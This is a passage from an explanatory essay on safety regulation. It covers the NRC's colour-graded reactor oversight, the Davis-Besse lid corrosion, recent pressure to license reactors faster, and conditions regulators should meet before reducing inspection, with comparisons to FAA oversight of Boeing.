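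Regulators can save time by not deciding the same question repeatedly. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan to write frequently used approvals into the general rules for large aircraft. This should reduce safety little, if at all, provided the earlier decisions were sound. Delegating more before fixing the known gaps would be riskier. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on how new technology enters existing models, which was central to the MAX case.

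### How nuclear inspectors decide where to look

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Until 2000, it also graded each plant every year or two in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. Plant owners complained that the grades were subjective. The grades also came too slowly to show a recent decline in performance.

The Reactor Oversight Process replaced those grades in April 2000. It rates each performance indicator and inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst.

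Plant owners report the indicators every quarter. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. It is green for up to three shutdowns, white above three, yellow above six and red above 25.

The colour of an inspection finding usually depends on how much the problem raised the risk of damage to the reactor core. If a broken pump raised the estimated yearly risk by five in a million, the finding would be white, because white covers increases of one to ten in a million. Yellow covers increases of up to 100 in a million, and red covers anything above that.

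A published table specifies how the NRC responds to the colours. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections that every plant receives. One white result brings an extra inspection to check that the owner has found and fixed the cause, while a single red one brings a much broader investigation. If performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC can keep the plant shut. Because the table sets the response in advance, the NRC doesn't have to argue with each owner about whether a bad result deserves more scrutiny.

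It is hard to tell whether more inspection hours make plants safer. The NRC sends the most inspectors to the plants with the worst results, so heavily inspected plants would look less safe even if every extra hour helped. Counts of findings are also hard to interpret. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that inspectors in the western region had recorded more than twice as many low-level findings per reactor as those in the southeast. The NRC had not worked out why. Western plants may have had more problems, or their inspectors may have been more likely to record them.

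### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water around the core. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

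The plant's performance indicators were green. The leak was well below the one gallon a minute that the plant's licence allowed from unidentified sources. The indicators were accurate about what they covered, but none of them measured corrosion, which was the most dangerous problem at the plant.

Other signs included a photograph from the 2000 refuelling that showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. Airborne rust and boric acid also clogged the filters on radiation monitors, so staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. Each sign had a harmless explanation on its own. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion but had incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant.

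The NRC also came close to ordering an earlier inspection. In 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, it asked owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise date in February. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the financial effect on the company had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid.

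The NRC gave the corrosion a red finding only after workers had discovered it by other means. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company around $600 million. The case is evidence that equipment needs direct inspection even when a plant's indicators are good, and the NRC responded by requiring more thorough inspections of reactor lids, whatever colour a plant's results were. It doesn't show that the new process was worse than the old one, because the corrosion had probably begun several years before 2000 and the old grades had missed it too.

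### Deadlines for new reactors

The NRC is now under pressure to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for some licence applications, and in May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the commission to decide on applications to build and run a new reactor within 18 months and on applications to keep an existing one running within 12. The order required the NRC to enforce these deadlines by limiting the hourly fees it can collect from applicants. It also called for changes to the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens", and for final rules by November 2026.

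Supporters of faster licensing argue that delays harm people, because coal and gas power stations keep polluting the air while new reactors wait for approval. They also object that a regulator paid by the hour has little reason to hurry. The NRC has shown that it can work faster. In December 2025, its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, nine months ahead of the original schedule. That review was for a construction permit, and the company needs a separate licence to operate the reactor.

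Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that fixed deadlines will push staff to approve designs before resolving their doubts, especially when the designs have little operating history. They also see a threat to the commission's independence. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. As with health insurers, meeting the deadlines won't by itself show that the reviews are still thorough.

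Faster licensing may also save less time than supporters hope. Licensing the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years, and the first took another 11 years to enter service. An 18-month licensing deadline would have cut about two and a half years from the total of 15.

### Conditions for lighter oversight

Regulators in both industries still need to save inspectors' time, and neither case shows that they should check everything. But the investigations suggest three conditions that a regulator should meet before it checks less.

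The first is independence, which depends on more than who employs the reviewer. Boeing's delegated staff reported to managers who cared about the schedule, and government officials at the FAA and NRC also gave weight to a company's costs. Someone without a stake in the schedule should therefore decide which risk tier a product belongs in, and reviewers need protection when they disagree with that decision.

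Reviewers also need the original evidence, such as the simulator result rather than just a summary that described MCAS as a small addition, or a look at the reactor lid rather than just a green indicator. Requiring Boeing to report any test with a catastrophic result would have added very little work, and the requirement would have applied even when other rules didn't require disclosure.

Finally, the regulator should decide in advance what will trigger a return to closer review. The NRC's table does this well for problems its indicators can detect, but the agency needs regular direct inspections to find the others. The FAA says it will continue to audit and monitor Boeing's production, but its July 2026 announcement doesn't specify what results would make it take the certificates back. Without a published threshold, the FAA would have to make that decision after a problem had appeared, with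 Boeing's deliveries at stake.
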